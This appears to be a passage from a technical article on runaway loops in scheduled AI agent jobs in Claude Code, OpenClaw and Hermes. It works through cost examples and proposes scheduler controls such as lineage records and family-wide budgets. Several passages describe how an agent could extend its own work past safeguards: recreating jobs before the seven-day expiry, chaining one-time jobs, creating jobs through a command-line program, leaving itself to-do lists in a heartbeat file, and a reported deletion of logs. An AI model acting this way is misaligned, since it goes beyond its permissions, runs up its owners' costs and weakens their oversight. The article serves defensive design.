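Developers can also store a generation number in the job's data and have the function increment it on each run. This works until a bug resets the number. The equivalent for an agent is a line in the prompt such as "this is run 7 of 16", which limits the agent no more effectively than the instruction to stop after five tries.

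The scheduler is a better place for the record. When a run requests a new job, the scheduler can save that run's identity with the job. It can also save the generation number and the identity and start date of the family, meaning the original job and all its descendants. The next run doesn't need access to this record, because the scheduler checks it before starting the run.

OpenClaw already carries some information forward to scheduled jobs. OpenClaw's *How automations work* explains that scheduled runs don't inherit the request state of the conversation that created them. But jobs can store which connected tools their creator was allowed to use, and OpenClaw's *v2026.8.1* release notes describe this as an upper limit that the software checks on every run. A scheduler that can store permissions this way could also store a generation number.

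If the owner of a Hermes agent lets scheduled runs create jobs, the new jobs join the same list as all the others, with no special ownership. This makes them easy to edit or delete, but the owner may not be able to tell which job created which. That makes a runaway loop harder to stop. Nous Research provides a command that keeps any scheduled run from starting, but overdue jobs run once the owner lifts the pause. To end the loop, the owner has to find and remove every job that belongs to it before then.

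The lineage record also has to be stored where the agent can't change or delete it. If the report about the deleted logs is accurate, a record kept in an ordinary file might have been deleted too.

Even a good record covers only the jobs that pass through the scheduler. Hermes removes the scheduling tool from scheduled runs, but its command-line program can also create jobs, and an agent with a terminal might be able to use it. A safer design would have the scheduler refuse any request from a scheduled run to create a job, however the request arrives.

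An agent can also leave work for a later run without creating a job. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) points out that an OpenClaw agent could write a to-do list into its heartbeat file and continue with it at the next heartbeat. A timer starts the next run, but the to-do list from the previous run determines what it does. A lineage record would correctly show that no run had started the next one, but the agent could still keep giving itself work indefinitely.

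### Sixteen generations, or sixteen days

If the lineage survives, the system can count generations, but it's hard to choose a limit. The wrong-queue loop goes through 16 generations in 3.2 seconds, while a job that schedules its successor an hour ahead takes 16 hours and a daily job takes 16 days.

The same limit can therefore be too strict for some jobs and too loose for others. An agent that writes a useful report each morning and schedules the next one would stop after 16 days. A build watcher that created a new job every ten minutes would stop after two hours and 40 minutes, perhaps before the build finished. If the owner raised the limit to 365 so that the daily reports could continue for a year, a faulty job that rescheduled itself every minute could also run 365 times, costing $146 in about six hours at 40 cents per run.

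An age limit has the opposite problem, since a seven-day limit allows only seven runs of a daily report but 10,080 runs of a job that repeats every minute. Using both limits helps, because the count stops fast loops long before they reach the age limit, which still catches the slow ones. A person would still need to renew the morning report from time to time, which seems reasonable for a job that spends money every day.

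A depth counter is less useful for repeating jobs because it counts generations, and running the same job again doesn't start a new one. The scheduler needs a separate count of runs for each job, and even that isn't enough if the job creates other jobs.

### One hourly job that becomes fifty

Suppose someone tells an agent, "Check the support inbox every hour." The agent creates an hourly job and saves the sentence as its prompt. An hour later, the job starts the agent with that prompt, which costs 40 cents per run. The agent checks the inbox and, taking the request literally, creates another hourly job with the same prompt.

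One job runs in the first round, two in the second, and then 4, 8, 16 and 32. In the sixth round, the 32 jobs try to create 32 more, but only 18 fit if the scheduler allows 50 jobs, as Claude Code does in each session. After six rounds, the jobs have run 63 times in total and cost $25.20. From the seventh round on, the 50 jobs cost $20 an hour, or $3,360 a week.

Claude Code might not reach that rate. It starts scheduled prompts only when it isn't busy, so 50 runs fit into an hour only if each takes no more than 72 seconds. If each took five minutes, 12 would fit, at a cost of $4.80 an hour. Hermes can run jobs in parallel, so the length of each job limits its rate less, although its owner can limit how many run at once.

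The table shows how different controls would affect the bill for the first week, or 168 rounds. The depth limits use the earlier numbering, where the conversation with the person is depth 0 and the original hourly job is depth 1.

| Control, in addition to the limit of 50 jobs | Runs in the first week | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 8,163 | $3,265 |
| Cap of $1 per run | 8,163 | $3,265 |
| Depth limit of 16 | 8,163 | $3,265 |
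| Depth limit of 2 | 7,175 | $2,870 |
| Depth limit of 1 | 168 | $67 |
| Budget of $25 for the family | 62 | $24.80 |

The per-run spending cap doesn't stop the loop because no run costs more than 40 cents. A step limit would also fail, and u/procrastinator_eng makes this point about Claude Code's maximum number of turns.

The depth limit of 16 has no effect either, because the list of jobs is full after six rounds, when the deepest job is only at depth 7.

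A limit of 2 saves only 12%. The new jobs can't create others, but the original job still creates one every hour. The number of jobs therefore grows by one each hour instead of doubling, and it reaches 50 after about two days.

A limit of 1, the default in Hermes, works well. The original job can't create other jobs, so it costs the $67 a week its owner expected. But a scheduled run can't arrange even useful follow-ups. If it finds a message saying "call back on Thursday", it has to ask a person to schedule the reminder.

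OpenClaw's pacing feature avoids part of this problem because a job can change the time of its own next check without creating another job. Since it remains the same job, a scheduler could track its age and run count and give it a budget. Nous Research recommends prompts that update an existing job over prompts that create a new one each time.

### A budget for the whole family

The $25 budget stops the family of jobs in the sixth round, when only 20 cents are left and the next run would cost 40. As with child agents, the shape of the tree doesn't affect the total spent.

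To enforce this, the scheduler needs a stored account for the family that outlasts every run. It would work like this:

1. A person approves the original job and its budget, and the scheduler opens an account.
2. When a run in the family creates a job, the scheduler links the new job to the same account.
3. Before any job in the family runs, the scheduler reserves the highest likely cost of the run.
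4. If the account can't cover that amount, the scheduler pauses the whole family and notifies the owner.

Each job could also receive a share of the budget, but setting the shares would require guessing how many more times a repeating job will run. A common account avoids this guess.

A fixed total budget doesn't suit a job meant to run indefinitely. The hourly check would use up $25 in 62 hours even if nothing went wrong. A weekly budget of $70 would cover a normal week with a little to spare, and the doubling family would exhaust it in the ninth round. The owner would lose one week's budget and learn of the problem on the first day.

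The limits described here for scheduled work in Claude Code, OpenClaw and Hermes apply to jobs, starts, time or failures. None caps the total dollars spent by a job and its descendants. For now, an owner can put all scheduled agents in a separate provider account or workspace with its own spending cap. Because every scheduled job shares the cap, the owner doesn't need to track which job created which. However, a runaway loop can use up the cap and stop the useful jobs too.

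Another weakness of a cap on the provider's side is that it doesn't remove jobs saved in a scheduler. Suppose the account has a daily cap of $200 and the family of jobs reaches it on the first day. The provider refuses further calls, but the 50 jobs stay in the scheduler and start again when the cap resets at midnight. By the end of the week, they have cost $1,400.

Resuming jobs automatically after a usage limit resets can restart a runaway loop. Hermes, for example, can hold jobs when an OpenAI Codex subscription's allowance runs out and resume them when it returns. That is the right behaviour for useful jobs, but when a family of jobs reaches its own budget, the scheduler should keep those jobs paused until a person restarts them.

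### Slower loops and younger jobs

OpenClaw's 30-second gap still allows 2,880 event turns a day. The Cloudflare alarm loop described earlier also woke each object that often, at a cost of about nine cents a day. At that rate, an agent costing 40 cents a turn would cost $1,152 a day. When either of OpenClaw's guards holds work back, the work resumes once the guard expires, which keeps events from getting lost but also lets the loop continue.

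A longer gap between runs helps more. At the same price, an agent limited to one run an hour can spend $9.60 a day, which gives its owner time to notice, but that still adds up to $3,504 over a year. Limiting how often an agent runs caps its total cost only if there is also a limit on how long the job can last.

Claude Code's seven-day expiry is meant to do this. For an ordinary forgotten task, it does, and the hourly check ends after about $67. Anyone who needs a task for longer can, in Anthropic's words, "cancel and recreate it before it expires". The model has tools for both steps, so an agent could do the same:

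- On day 0, the agent creates an hourly job, which will expire on day 7.
- On day 6, a run of that job creates an identical one and deletes the original. The new job will expire on day 13.
- On day 12, a run of the second job does the same again, and the third job will expire on day 19.

No job ever reaches the age of seven days, and the agent uses at most two of its 50 job slots, so the work can continue forever without breaking either limit. A prompt such as "make sure this check keeps running" would be enough to cause this, even if the agent isn't trying to evade the limits.

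A chain of one-time jobs might avoid the expiry, because the rule covers repeating tasks. Each job runs once, creates the next one and deletes itself. Such a chain is probably the closest agent equivalent of the wrong-queue loop.

In the doubling example, the agent doesn't need to renew any jobs. When the original job expires after a week, it frees one of the 50 places, and the next run to create a job fills it.

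The scheduler can fix this by measuring a job's age from the start of its family. A replacement created on day 6 would inherit the original start date and still expire on day 7. A person could renew the job, which would set a new start date. The scheduler needs lineage here as well, to distinguish a person's renewal request from one made by a scheduled run.

Failure limits don't stop a loop whose runs succeed. OpenClaw disables a repeating job after ten consecutive failed runs, which would take ten hours for an hourly job and ten days for a daily one. This helps with problems like a corrupted record, but one successful run resets the count, and every run in the inbox example succeeds.

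Asking a person first is more promising. When an OpenClaw agent offers to turn a repeated request into a schedule, it states the task and the time in plain words and waits for confirmation. The owner of the support inbox would probably notice the second request to check it every hour. But nobody is there to confirm a request made during a 3 a.m. run. The scheduler could save the request as a paused job until someone approves it, and Hermes already lets users create paused jobs.

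Checks for lack of progress need a similar change, because a new session has no earlier calls to compare. One solution is OpenClaw's condition watchers, small scripts that save up to 16 KB between checks. A script can fetch the build server's status, compare it with the previous one and start the agent only if it has changed. A frozen build would then trigger almost no model calls, although the script would still need a deadline like the build watcher's.

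### How each defence holds up

The last column gives the source of each judgement. Only the proposed changes for which the table names a product have evidence from use.

| Defence | Assumption in serverless systems | Does it hold for follow-up jobs? | Change needed | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lineage | Each event carries a record of its cause | Usually not, because a timer starts a fresh event | The scheduler stores the parent, family and generation | AWS documentation for the gap, reasoning for the change |
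| Depth counter | Generations follow quickly, and most useful chains are short | Only partly, because delays vary and repeating jobs add no depth | Block job creation in scheduled runs, or add age and budget limits | Hermes documentation for the block, reasoning for the rest |
| Step limit or cap per run | The costly repetition happens within one execution | No, because each run starts a new count | One budget for the whole family | Incident report for the turn limit, reasoning for the budget |
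| Account spending cap | Refusing calls gives the owner time to remove the loop | Only until the cap resets, if the jobs remain saved | Pause the jobs until a person restarts them | Hermes documentation for held jobs, reasoning for the change |
| Rate limit | Someone will notice before a slowed loop costs much | Often not, because each agent run is expensive | Add an end date or a total budget | OpenClaw documentation for the limit, reasoning for the costs |
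| Age limit | Repeated work keeps its original date | Not if a run can create a replacement | Measure age from the start of the family | Claude Code documentation for the expiry, reasoning for agents renewing jobs |
| Failure limit | A faulty process eventually returns errors | Only for jobs that fail | Combine it with a budget | OpenClaw documentation and the heartbeat incident |
| Progress check | The history is available in one place | Not when each run starts a new session | Save results between runs and compare them | OpenClaw documentation for saved state, reasoning for its use against runaways |
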